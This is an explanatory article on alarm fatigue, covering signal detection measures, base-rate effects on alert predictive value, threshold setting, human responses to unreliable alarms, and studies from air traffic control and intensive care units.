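# Alarm fatigue, signal detection and automated alert filtering

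## How alarms decide: thresholds, errors and rare events

Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after a person has encountered many that were false or required no action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a desensitisation of staff that has several causes and can harm both patients and staff. Much of the research comes from hospitals, but the same conditions arise in industrial control rooms and in security operations centres, where analysts watch for network intrusions. One common remedy is an automated filter that dismisses some alerts, which nobody then reviews, and escalates the rest to a human. This leaves people with fewer alerts to review, but the filter can also dismiss an alert about a real event.

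A pulse oximeter is a sensor that clips to a patient's finger and measures how much oxygen the blood carries. Software in the monitor, called the detector, compares each reading with a threshold, such as 90% saturation, and raises an alarm when the reading falls below it. A filter may hold the alarm back for some seconds in case the reading recovers, and a nurse hears whatever the filter lets through. In computer security, where alarms are usually called alerts, an activity log takes the place of the sensor. An intrusion detection program searches the log for suspicious entries, and a filter sorts the resulting alerts before an analyst opens any of them. In either setting, a real event can go unaddressed because the detector raises no alert, the filter dismisses the alert, or the person does not act on it.

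### False alarms and alarms that need no action

A "nonactionable alarm" is any alarm that requires no response, either because the reading was wrong or because the condition was harmless. If a patient moves and the oximeter loses its signal, the monitor may show a fall in oxygen that never happened, which is a false alarm. If a child's heart rate briefly passes the limit and settles without treatment, the reading is correct but the nurse has nothing to do.

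Studies can get very different results depending on whether they count false alarms or nonactionable ones. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed patients and nurses in a children's hospital and classified each alarm from the recordings. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's physiological state, and actionable if it was valid and led, or should have led, to an intervention or a bedside consultation. Among the intensive care alarms for clinical conditions, 75.6% were valid and only 12.9% were actionable. On a general ward, the figures were 38.9% and 1.0%. The gap was widest for heart rate alarms in intensive care, of which 95.4% were valid and 1.0% were actionable. About a quarter of the intensive care alarms for clinical conditions were therefore false, but 87% were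 nonactionable. Bonafide and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because other studies use them in different senses.

"Actionable" has no single definition. The international standard for medical alarm systems, IEC 60601-1-8, ties the word to an intervention expected within a time window. Klopfenstein and colleagues adapted this definition so that a computer could label millions of past alarms from hospital records. Under their rules, an alarm is actionable if staff performed a suitable intervention soon after it began. Examining the patient or repositioning a slipped sensor does not count. An alarm that should have brought help but brought none is therefore not actionable either, because the record contains no intervention. Bonafide and colleagues would have called that alarm actionable, but their method is slow because a clinician must judge each recording. The records-based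 method is faster but risks treating past neglect as evidence that an alarm did not matter.

Lees and Lee (2007) draw a similar distinction for driving in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*. False alarms correspond to no threat, and the driver cannot interpret them. Unnecessary alarms sound in situations that meet the algorithm's criteria for a hazard but that the driver does not judge to be hazardous.

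All the error rates below depend on what counts as a real event. In the children's hospital, about 95 in 100 intensive care heart rate alarms were right that the heart rate was outside the limits, but only 1 in 100 was for a child who needed help.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

Once the event is defined, each check by a detector has one of four outcomes. An alert is a hit if the event is real and a false alarm if there is no event. Silence is a miss if the event is real and a correct rejection if there is no event. The hit rate is the share of real events that raise an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events that do. These two rates describe the detector completely; the miss rate, for example, is one minus the hit rate. The false alarm rate differs from the share of alerts that are false, which is often much larger.

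Errors occur because the evidence is ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with a test for glaucoma, a disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A clinic that treats 30 and above as positive will miss diseased eyes below 30 and wrongly flag healthy ones at or above it. Lowering the threshold would detect more diseased eyes but also flag more healthy ones, while raising it would reduce both numbers.

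Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists later took up, turns this picture into measurements. It assumes one bell-shaped distribution of evidence for non-events and another, further to the right, for events. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between their two means in standard deviations, and it expresses how well the detector separates events from non-events wherever the threshold lies. A second measure, c, locates the threshold relative to the point where the two curves cross. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

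d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it. A detector with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.10 has z values of 1.645 and −1.282, so d′ is about 2.93 and c is about −0.18. A d′ of zero would mean that the detector could not tell events from non-events, so 2.93 is a good separation. The negative c means that the threshold is slightly lenient, favouring alerts.

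The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the lower left corner, where the detector almost never raises an alert, to the upper right, where it almost always does. A better detector's curve bows further towards the upper left. The area under the curve is a common summary of accuracy, ranging from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event has stronger evidence than a randomly chosen non-event. For the detector above, the area is about 0.98.

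The formula for d′ separates accuracy from the threshold only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal width particularly doubtful. Testing that assumption takes more than one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, so an analyst needs graded output, such as a risk score, to compute the rates at several thresholds. Small trials can also be a problem, because if a detector catches all 20 events, its observed hit rate is 1 and z is infinite. One remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of events and non-events, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21.

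### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Neither d′ nor the ROC curve takes account of how often events happen. Suppose that the same detector makes 10,000 checks, and that real events are present in 10 of them. On average the outcomes are these:

| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.5 | 999 | 1,008.5 |
| No alert | 0.5 | 8,991 | 8,991.5 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

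Of roughly 1,009 alerts, fewer than ten concern a real event. The predictive value, meaning the share of alerts that report a real event, is 0.94%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form:

predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

The base rate is the frequency of real events among all the cases examined, here one in a thousand. Non-events are so common that false alarms on a tenth of them far outnumber correct alarms, even when the detector catches nearly all the events. Improving the hit rate would hardly help, since a detector that caught all 10 events would still have a predictive value of about 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to one in a thousand, would raise the predictive value to roughly 49% at the original hit rate. Silence is very informative, since an event is missed in only about one silent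 check in 18,000.

Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect detection, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a predictive value of 66%. A more realistic hit rate of 0.7 lowers this only to 58%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it falls to about 2%. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events a day, so this last rate produces about 100 false alarms daily. He thought staff could in principle investigate that many, but worried that they would stop trying because so few alerts would be worth the effort. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and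 relied on studies of plant operators. He also assumed the frequencies, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact size and holds wherever benign activity vastly outnumbers attacks.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed analytically that a sensitive warning system with a low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false warnings, because impending collisions are rare.

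A manufacturer therefore cannot state a predictive value for a device on its own. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues point out in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that hit and false alarm rates stay the same as long as the detector and the two kinds of case do, while predictive values change with how often events occur. A monitor that gives useful alarms among very sick patients can thus produce almost only false alarms on a ward where few patients deteriorate. Predictive value is also what the people responding to alarms experience, and they respond more slowly and less often when it is low.

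### Where the threshold should go

A predictive value below 1% looks like a design failure, and sometimes it is one. It can also be the outcome of a sound calculation. At any level of evidence, raising an alert risks the cost of a false alarm and staying silent risks the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, an alert is worthwhile when

P(event | evidence) × cost of miss > P(non-event | evidence) × cost of false alarm

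By Bayes' rule, the odds of an event after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio states how much more probable the evidence is during an event than without one. The condition then becomes a threshold on the likelihood ratio:

optimal threshold = [P(non-event) ÷ P(event)] × [cost of false alarm ÷ cost of miss]

Swets and colleagues give a fuller version that also includes the benefits of correct decisions, and they credit it to 1954 work by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. The threshold is higher when events are rare and lower when misses do more harm.

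In the worked case the first ratio is 9,990 to 10, or 999. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the product is 0.999, which places the threshold almost exactly where the two curves cross. The table below applies the formula to the same detector (d′ = 2.93) for several assumed miss costs.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Optimal likelihood ratio | Events caught, of 10 | False alarms in 10,000 checks | Predictive value |
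|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 74% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.6 | 12 | 28% |
| 100 | 10 | 7.5 | 122 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.3 | 716 | 1.3% |
| 1,700 | 0.59 | 9.5 | 999 | 0.9% |

The last row is the original detector. A designer who believes that a miss is about 1,700 times worse than a false alarm should accept its 999 false alarms, and that belief is easy to defend where a miss can mean a death. If a miss is only 1,000 times worse, the errors at the original setting are as bad as 1,499 false alarms and those at the optimal setting are as bad as about 1,433, so the exact threshold hardly matters. Switching the detector off would be as bad as 10,000 false alarms. Alerts at the strictest setting are by far the most likely to be real, but that setting misses eight events in ten.

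One weakness of this defence of frequent alarms is that the formula gives every false alarm the same weight, whether it is the first of the day or the nine-hundredth. If frequent false alarms make people slower to answer the next alarm, each one also reduces the value of later hits, and some events that the detector caught go unanswered. The best threshold for detector and person together is then stricter than the table suggests. How much stricter depends on how strongly people react to false alarms, which cannot be calculated from the formula.

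In practice, many thresholds do not come from any such calculation. Swets and colleagues examined HIV screening tests, whose manufacturers had set the thresholds without publishing a rationale. The tests were originally used to screen donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint. The thresholds stayed the same when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people, for whom a false positive is far more harmful, and across groups with estimated infection rates from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. With the harms and benefits of each outcome held constant, that range alone would move the optimal likelihood ratio from about 3,000 to near 1.

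Letting users set the threshold does not reliably solve the problem. Botzer and colleagues had participants set the threshold of a red or green cue that marked products as faulty or intact. All participants knew the fault rate and the payoffs. One group also received the cue's hit and false alarm rates, and another its predictive values. No group set the thresholds optimally, though the group with predictive values came closest. In earlier experiments, people consistently moved the threshold in the right direction, but not as far as rare events or unequal payoffs would justify.

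### Moving a threshold and adding information

In every row of the table of costs, more hits come with more false alarms, because the detector itself does not change. Swets and colleagues describe the same trade-off in breast cancer screening. In their illustration, a radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of cancer detects 80 of 100 cancers and flags 20 of 100 healthy women. One who acts on a 2% probability detects 95 cancers and flags 50 healthy women. Because d′ is about 1.7 in both cases, the 15 extra cancers detected reflect a lower threshold, not greater skill.

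According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the only way to raise the hit rate while lowering the false alarm rate is to reduce the overlap between the distributions. That requires better evidence, or better use of the existing evidence. In an experiment reported by Swets and colleagues, general radiologists read 118 mammograms in their usual way. Months later they read them again, but rated each image on a checklist of features and saw a probability of cancer, computed by a statistical rule built on specialists' ratings of other cases. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false positive rate of 0.20, the hit rate rose from 0.67 to 0.80. The radiologists could instead have kept the old hit rate and cut the false positive rate from 0.20 to 0.08. For 1,000 patients at a referral hospital where 32% have cancer, that means 42 more cancers found or 82 fewer false positives. In a second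 study, the gain was much larger for difficult images than for the full set.

The same reasoning applies to filters. A filter that uses only the detector's score can only impose a stricter threshold, however elaborate its rules. One that also uses a second sensor, the patient's history or a part of the signal that the detector did not use may separate events from non-events better. If this extra information raised d′ in the worked case from 2.93 to 4, and a miss still counted 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold would give 9.8 detected events instead of 9.3 and about 227 false alarms instead of 716. The predictive value would still be only about 4%, because the events would be as rare as before.

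When the base rate is low, most positive results can be false even after a second test. Swets and colleagues cite estimates for HIV testing among a company's employees, of whom about 3 in 1,000 were infected. Even after a positive result on both a screening test and a more conclusive confirmatory test, the probability of infection was only 0.13.

Radiologists adopted a two-stage procedure long before automated filters were common. In 1949 L. H. Garland pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, and later work traced the disagreement partly to different thresholds. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the remedy was to examine all images with a lenient criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict criterion. A detector followed by a filter works in the same order. The filter receives only the detector's alerts, so it cannot recover events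 the detector missed, but it can dismiss real events the detector caught. If the detector catches 95% of real events and the filter dismisses a tenth of the alerts about them, 85.5% of real events reach a person.

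## How people respond to alarms that are often wrong

An alarm that gets past the filter is useful only if someone acts on it. Psychologists have studied this step for decades, mostly by giving volunteers an alarm that is wrong at a known rate and timing their responses. In most of these experiments, people respond to unreliable alarms more slowly or less often. It is less clear why, or whether professionals who can check in other ways behave the same way.

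### The cry-wolf effect

In a series of experiments collected in his book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock and examined how a false alarm changed their reaction to later threats. He treated fear and protective behaviour as separate outcomes, since a person may feel less afraid after a false alarm and still take precautions. In one design, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began, although protection worked equally well at any time before the shock. When waiting does not reduce protection, someone who has lost confidence in the first warning can wait for the next, so a loss of trust may appear as a slower response rather than no response.

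Getty, Swets, Pickett and Gonthier (1995) measured this slowing. Their participants kept a moving object on target while also answering warnings. The experimenters varied the warnings' predictive value, which is the proportion that were true, and people responded more slowly when it was lower. Some slowing is sensible if answering means neglecting other work. When a quarter of warnings are true, there are three needless interruptions for every useful one, so responding immediately is worthwhile only if a delay in a real emergency does more than three times as much harm as an interruption.

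That calculation gives the same result for every alarm of the same kind, so someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones should answer all of them or none. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that only about 10% of their participants did this. About 90% answered some alarms and ignored others, in proportion to how many they expected to be true.

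Matching can be expensive. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true, that a person answers a quarter of them at random, and that missing a real event is as bad as ten wasted responses:

| Strategy | Real events answered | False alarms answered | Total cost, in wasted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Answer a quarter at random | 6.25 | 18.75 | 206 |
| Answer none | 0 | 0 | 250 |

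When only a quarter of alarms are real, people who match their response rate to that share miss three-quarters of the real events, which is almost as bad as switching the alarm off. They miss fewer if a quick look at the underlying data helps them choose which alarms to answer.

Matching also occurs in simple betting choices. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports experiments with real money in which people kept matching even when the outcomes had no pattern to exploit. It also reports that many of these people rated always choosing the likelier outcome as the better strategy once someone described it to them. People who matched scored lower than those who always chose the likelier outcome on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. Matching therefore seems to be an intuitive habit that people can override but often do not. If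 the same holds for alarms, telling staff which alarms they should always answer might help them catch some real events they now miss, without any change to the detector.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

People use an alarm system even when it is quiet. A nurse who trusts a monitor's silence can attend to another patient, while one who does not will keep looking at the screen. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer proposed separate names for trust in an alarm and trust in its silence. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines reliance as refraining from action as long as there is no alert.

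In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance because they lower the predictive value of an alarm, while misses should reduce reliance because they lower the predictive value of silence. A person using the detector in the worked case above should therefore doubt its alerts but trust that nothing is wrong when it is silent.

Meyer's own participants adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were, and they kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. They found an invalid warning particularly hard to ignore when the display combined it with the continuous information they were judging. Giving a worthless warning too much weight is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect.

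*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, tested whether the two kinds of trust are separate. Thirty-two students steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out the gauge's value, compare it with a permitted range that changed on every trial, and press a key if the value went outside that range. After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them. One group worked unaided. The others had an automated aid that announced failures in a synthesised voice, and the aid was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, and the experimenters told students which kind of error to expect.

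| Aid | Alarms in 80 trials | Alarms that were true | Silent trials without a failure | Response time to a true alarm | Student's d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 72 | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

As expected, false alarms reduced compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid. They also detected failures less accurately than students who had no aid, although they could have matched that group by ignoring the voice. The miss-prone aid did not slow responses to its alarms. Students who used it watched the gauge for themselves and missed only 5% of the failures that the aid missed.

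Unexpectedly, false alarms reduced students' reliance on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alarms. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. Yet in the seconds before any alarm or failure, their tracking error in the steering task averaged 243, against 182 with the miss-prone aid and roughly 100 to 130 in the unaided and perfect-aid groups. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, but students with the false-alarm-prone aid clearly steered worse than those with the perfect one.

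Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Frequent sounds may pull attention away from steering. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so people may decide that the aid is generally bad without asking which of its signals is bad. Or students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubted this last reason because the students' decisions were slower, not faster. It remains plausible because the aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials. Unlike someone using a system that stays silent for hours, a student starting a trial could expect an alarm within seconds and had good reason to look early.

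Eye-tracking results match the steering results. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, a 2005 study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, participants flew a simulated drone with similar aids, and frequent false alarms led them to look more at the gauges and less at other tasks. Other experimenters have found that misses can also reduce compliance slightly. The two kinds of trust therefore seem related, though each type of error mainly reduces one of them.

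Not every experiment found false alarms more harmful than misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a traffic alert that produced four false alarms for every miss. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, they report that this setting lowered compliance but improved accuracy and performance on the concurrent task. They concluded that the serious consequences of misses can justify a higher false alarm rate. Dixon's aid was an extreme case, since it sounded on 80% of the trials in which nothing was wrong. When it sounded, the probability of a failure rose only from 50% to 56%, so students had little reason to stop checking for themselves.

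### How reliable an aid must be to help

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an automated aid must be to be worth having. They gathered 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did the same task with and without an aid. They scored each comparison as positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly worsened it, and zero otherwise. They fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all its judgements that were correct. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), below which an aid was more likely to worsen performance than improve it.

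This figure is uncertain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They dropped seven of the original studies, most of which lacked a proper comparison with unaided performance, and added three others. The crossing point moved only to 65%, but its confidence interval now ran from 39% to 72%.

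The evidence of harm was also narrow. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with the aid came from two studies, including Dixon's, by one research group, and used very similar tasks. Without those studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate. Among aids that were 60% to 67% reliable, effects ranged from a loss of 2.4 standard deviations to a gain of 3.2. The largest gains in that range came from an artificial visual search that was the participants' only task, while the losses came from flight simulations in which participants did several tasks at once. Whether an aid of a given reliability helps or hinders may therefore depend on whether the person using it has time to check it.

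Reliability is a poor guide when real events are rare, because it counts every correct silence as a success. The detector in the worked case is right in 90% of its checks, far above the 70% mark, although 99% of its alerts are false. A detector that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time. Rein and colleagues had this problem with Conflict Probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted every correctly ignored pair of aircraft, and below it when they counted none.

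They also looked for a minimum predictive value, which would be more useful to a designer, but found no dependable relationship between predictive value and benefit. In one visual search study, an aid helped people even though only 23% of its alerts were true. These results are compatible with Getty's finding that people respond more slowly to alarms of low predictive value. A slow response can still be better than searching without help, and the tasks in the pooled studies differed so much that the effect of any one property would be hard to see.

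### Three explanations of a missed alarm

The term "alarm fatigue" covers several possible reasons why someone fails to answer a true alarm after many false ones. The person may have become desensitised to the sound and no longer notice it, may have heard it and judged from experience that it was probably false, or may have had no time to respond. These explanations lead to different predictions.

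| Explanation | What should make responses worse | What should restore them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory desensitisation | More alarms, whether true or false | Fewer alarms, a new sound or a rest |
| Reasoned discounting | A lower share of true alarms | Better alarms, or evidence that this one is true |
| Lack of time | More competing work, even if every alarm is true | More staff or fewer tasks |

Dixon's experiment helps to separate discounting from desensitisation, although that was not its purpose. The perfect aid sounded 40 times and the miss-prone aid only eight, but all the alarms from both were true. Students answered them equally fast, so the fivefold difference in the number of alarms had no visible effect. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded 72 times, less than twice as often as the perfect one, but responses took four times as long. Students using it still agreed with 93% of its true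 alarms, so they heard them, and the delay suggests that they checked the gauge first. They agreed with only 35% of its false alarms. These results fit discounting much better than desensitisation. However, the test lasted only about 40 minutes, and desensitisation might need weeks of exposure to the same sound.

Discounting also explains why Bliss's participants adjusted their response rate to the share of true alarms. Predictive value clearly affects how people respond, but they do not appear to reason about it as a statistician would. People who match probabilities often use a strategy they would reject on reflection, and Meyer's participants kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Breznitz's work on fear suggests that a false alarm also weakens the emotional reaction to the next threat, without any deliberate estimate of its probability.

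Lack of time cannot explain the differences between Dixon's groups, because they all had the same steering task. It may still matter greatly at work, because false alarms take time to check. At one minute each, the 999 false alarms in the worked case would take more than 16 hours. Each interruption also lasts longer than the check. In *Signal Design Handbook*, a guide to alarms for air traffic control, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) describe a "resumption lag" while a controller gathers their thoughts and returns to the previous task. Because of this lost time, someone who trusts every alarm could still miss a real event.

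The right remedy depends on which explanation applies. Discarding half of all alarms at random would relieve someone who was desensitised or overloaded, but it would not change the behaviour of someone who was discounting alarms, because the same share of the remaining alarms would be true. Removing mostly false alarms should help in all three cases. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin suggest another approach, which is to display the system's estimate of how likely a hazard is. That could help people discount low-probability alarms and still act on high-probability ones.

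### What laboratory tasks leave out

Dixon's students earned nine dollars an hour and a performance bonus, and nobody was hurt if they missed a failure. Low stakes may make people more willing to ignore an alarm than they would be at work. Other features of the experiment probably made the task easier than real monitoring. The screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student's answer was correct, so a student who wrongly ignored an alarm found out within seconds. A nurse or security analyst may learn of the same mistake much later or not at all. Failures occurred in half of all trials, whereas real events may occur in one check out of a thousand. The students also had only 40 minutes to learn or lose the habit of responding to alarms.

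Laboratory tasks also limit what people can know. The students could check the aid only by reading an awkward gauge, and nothing in the previous minutes helped them foresee a failure. Professionals often follow a situation as it develops and may know something is wrong before the alarm sounds. Nurses on real wards, whose response times have been studied separately, know their patients' histories, for example.

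### The air traffic exception

Researchers have tested for the cry-wolf effect among experienced air traffic controllers handling real aircraft, after investigators partly blamed it for some collisions. Radar centres use a system called Conflict Alert, which projects the current speed and heading of each aircraft and warns controllers two to three minutes before two of them would come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined recorded flight paths around 495 of these alerts. They judged whether each alert was true and whether a controller had then changed an aircraft's course. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between centres.

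Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts were not measurably slower to answer true ones, and the study found no evidence that they missed more of them. Slower responses or more missed alerts would be expected if controllers were discounting alerts. They did leave more alerts unanswered overall, but the additional ones appeared to be false. An earlier version of the analysis covered 497 alerts from five facilities. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, the same group also reported that a higher false alert rate was not associated with more cases in which aircraft came too close to each other.

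The controllers could be selective because they did not depend on the alert. They watched the same aircraft on radar and often ordered a change of course before the system warned them. In a 2007 FAA technical report, controllers also did not respond to most alerts, and when they did act, it was usually before the alert. A low response rate can therefore mean that people are doing their job well. But when two flight paths were hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system and complied with it less. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert's algorithm needed no substantial change, except possibly to help with these difficult cases.

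The study is good evidence that false alarms need not lead to neglect, but weaker evidence that they did no harm at all. About 270 of the alerts were true, or some 54 per facility if they were evenly spread, so the study could have failed to detect a modest rise in missed alerts. In *Say Again? #44*, a columnist for the aviation site AVweb recalled what happened when Conflict Alert began to include aircraft flying under visual rules, whose pilots are responsible for seeing and avoiding others. The columnist described added protection but slightly less vigilance and a duller reaction to the alert, and thought these effects probably cancelled out. One person's recollection is weaker evidence than radar records, but it concerns a change over time in the same place, which the study's comparison between centres could not detect.

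Many alerts that controllers ignore are nonactionable rather than false. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin give the example of two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways. They briefly point towards each other, so the software predicts a collision, although both will keep turning. In other cases, the controller has already planned a solution but has no way to tell the system. Such alerts are easy to understand and dismiss. Like the unnecessary driver warnings that Lees and Lee described, they may damage trust less than alarms with no visible cause.

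Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at radar centres were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low. They based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so a real alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance. The hospital labels that Klopfenstein and colleagues drew from records have the same weakness. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin report that controllers often consider the low-altitude warning more urgent than the conflict alert and may answer it faster. If the nuisance estimates are roughly right, predictive value alone does not determine how quickly controllers act. This makes sense if people weigh the consequences of being wrong as well as the chance that the alarm is true.

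The American result may not extend to much worse systems. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace. These alerts serve the same purpose as Conflict Alert, and all but two were false. Controllers there had several other tools for anticipating conflicts, including a flight plan probe and monitors that check whether aircraft keep to their assigned routes and heights. Those tools may protect controllers from the alert's errors, but they also give them little reason to pay attention to it. With so few true alerts, it is almost impossible to tell from the records whether controllers would still respond to one.

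## Alarm load and response times in hospitals

Nurses often hear an alarm while they are with another patient, so they cannot always watch a problem develop as air traffic controllers do on radar. They also hear many alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. About 85% of these appeared only as text on a screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients for 12 hours would hear about 187 alarms from their monitors, plus those from neighbouring beds.

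Many of these alarms were for conditions that staff already knew about or would not treat. The most common type, with 854,901 alarms, was for premature ventricular contractions, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. When hospital monitoring began in the late 1960s, doctors thought these beats led to dangerous rhythms and treated them with drugs. In 1989 a large trial linked the drugs to more deaths than a placebo, and doctors stopped routinely treating the beats. Monitors were still generating alarms for them 24 years later, although the alarms were silent in these units. Drew and colleagues did not recommend abolishing the alarm, because the beats can precede a lethal rhythm in patients taking certain drugs.

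Alarm limits that did not suit the patient added to the load. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the hospital's default upper limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the repeated rhythm alarm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

The alarm load also depends on the patients. MIMIC II, an earlier intensive care database, contained only 48 alarms per bed per day. All its patients had a pressure line in an artery, and Drew and colleagues think these patients were more sedated and moved less, which would have disturbed the signal less.

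### Judging which alarms were true

Four nurse scientists on Drew's team examined 12,671 alarms for six types of heart rhythm disturbance. For each alarm, they looked at a ten-second recording from seven electrocardiogram (ECG) leads, which are different electrical views of the same heartbeat. They could also consult blood pressure and oximeter traces and the patient's medical record.

The annotators used written rules to decide whether each alarm was true. An asystole alarm, for example, means the monitor has detected no heartbeat for five or six seconds. The annotators accepted it as true if arterial pressure fell to near zero at the same moment or the record described a cardiac arrest. They rejected it if they could see a heartbeat in any ECG lead or a steady pulse in the oximeter trace. They also rejected it if the alarm lasted more than a minute and the record contained no sign that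 staff had noticed a collapse. When pairs of annotators independently judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95% of them.

Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false, but the share varied widely between types:

| Alarm | What the monitor claims to have detected | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic activity with no proper heartbeat | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 5–6 seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
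| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more ventricular beats at 100 per minute or faster | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Six or more ventricular beats at 50–100 per minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more ventricular beats at 50 per minute or slower | 1,260 | 96.7% |

The overall figure applies only to these six types, which made up about 3% of the audible alarms. One patient accounted for 5,725 of the alarms of these types, or 45%. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too, so the result still holds.

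Only 9% of the false alarms came with a poor signal, so loose or worn electrodes were not the main cause. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, the annotators could see a heartbeat in at least one lead. The monitor therefore had the evidence to avoid most of these errors, and an algorithm that used all seven leads might better separate real events from non-events. Nurses had less information than the annotators because the bedside screen showed only two leads. If a movement such as toothbrushing disturbed both, the patient could appear to have a lethal rhythm.

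Many true alarms needed no treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia were true. Only 12 of these lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. To find them, staff would have had to pick out about one in every 320 alarms for that rhythm, true or false.

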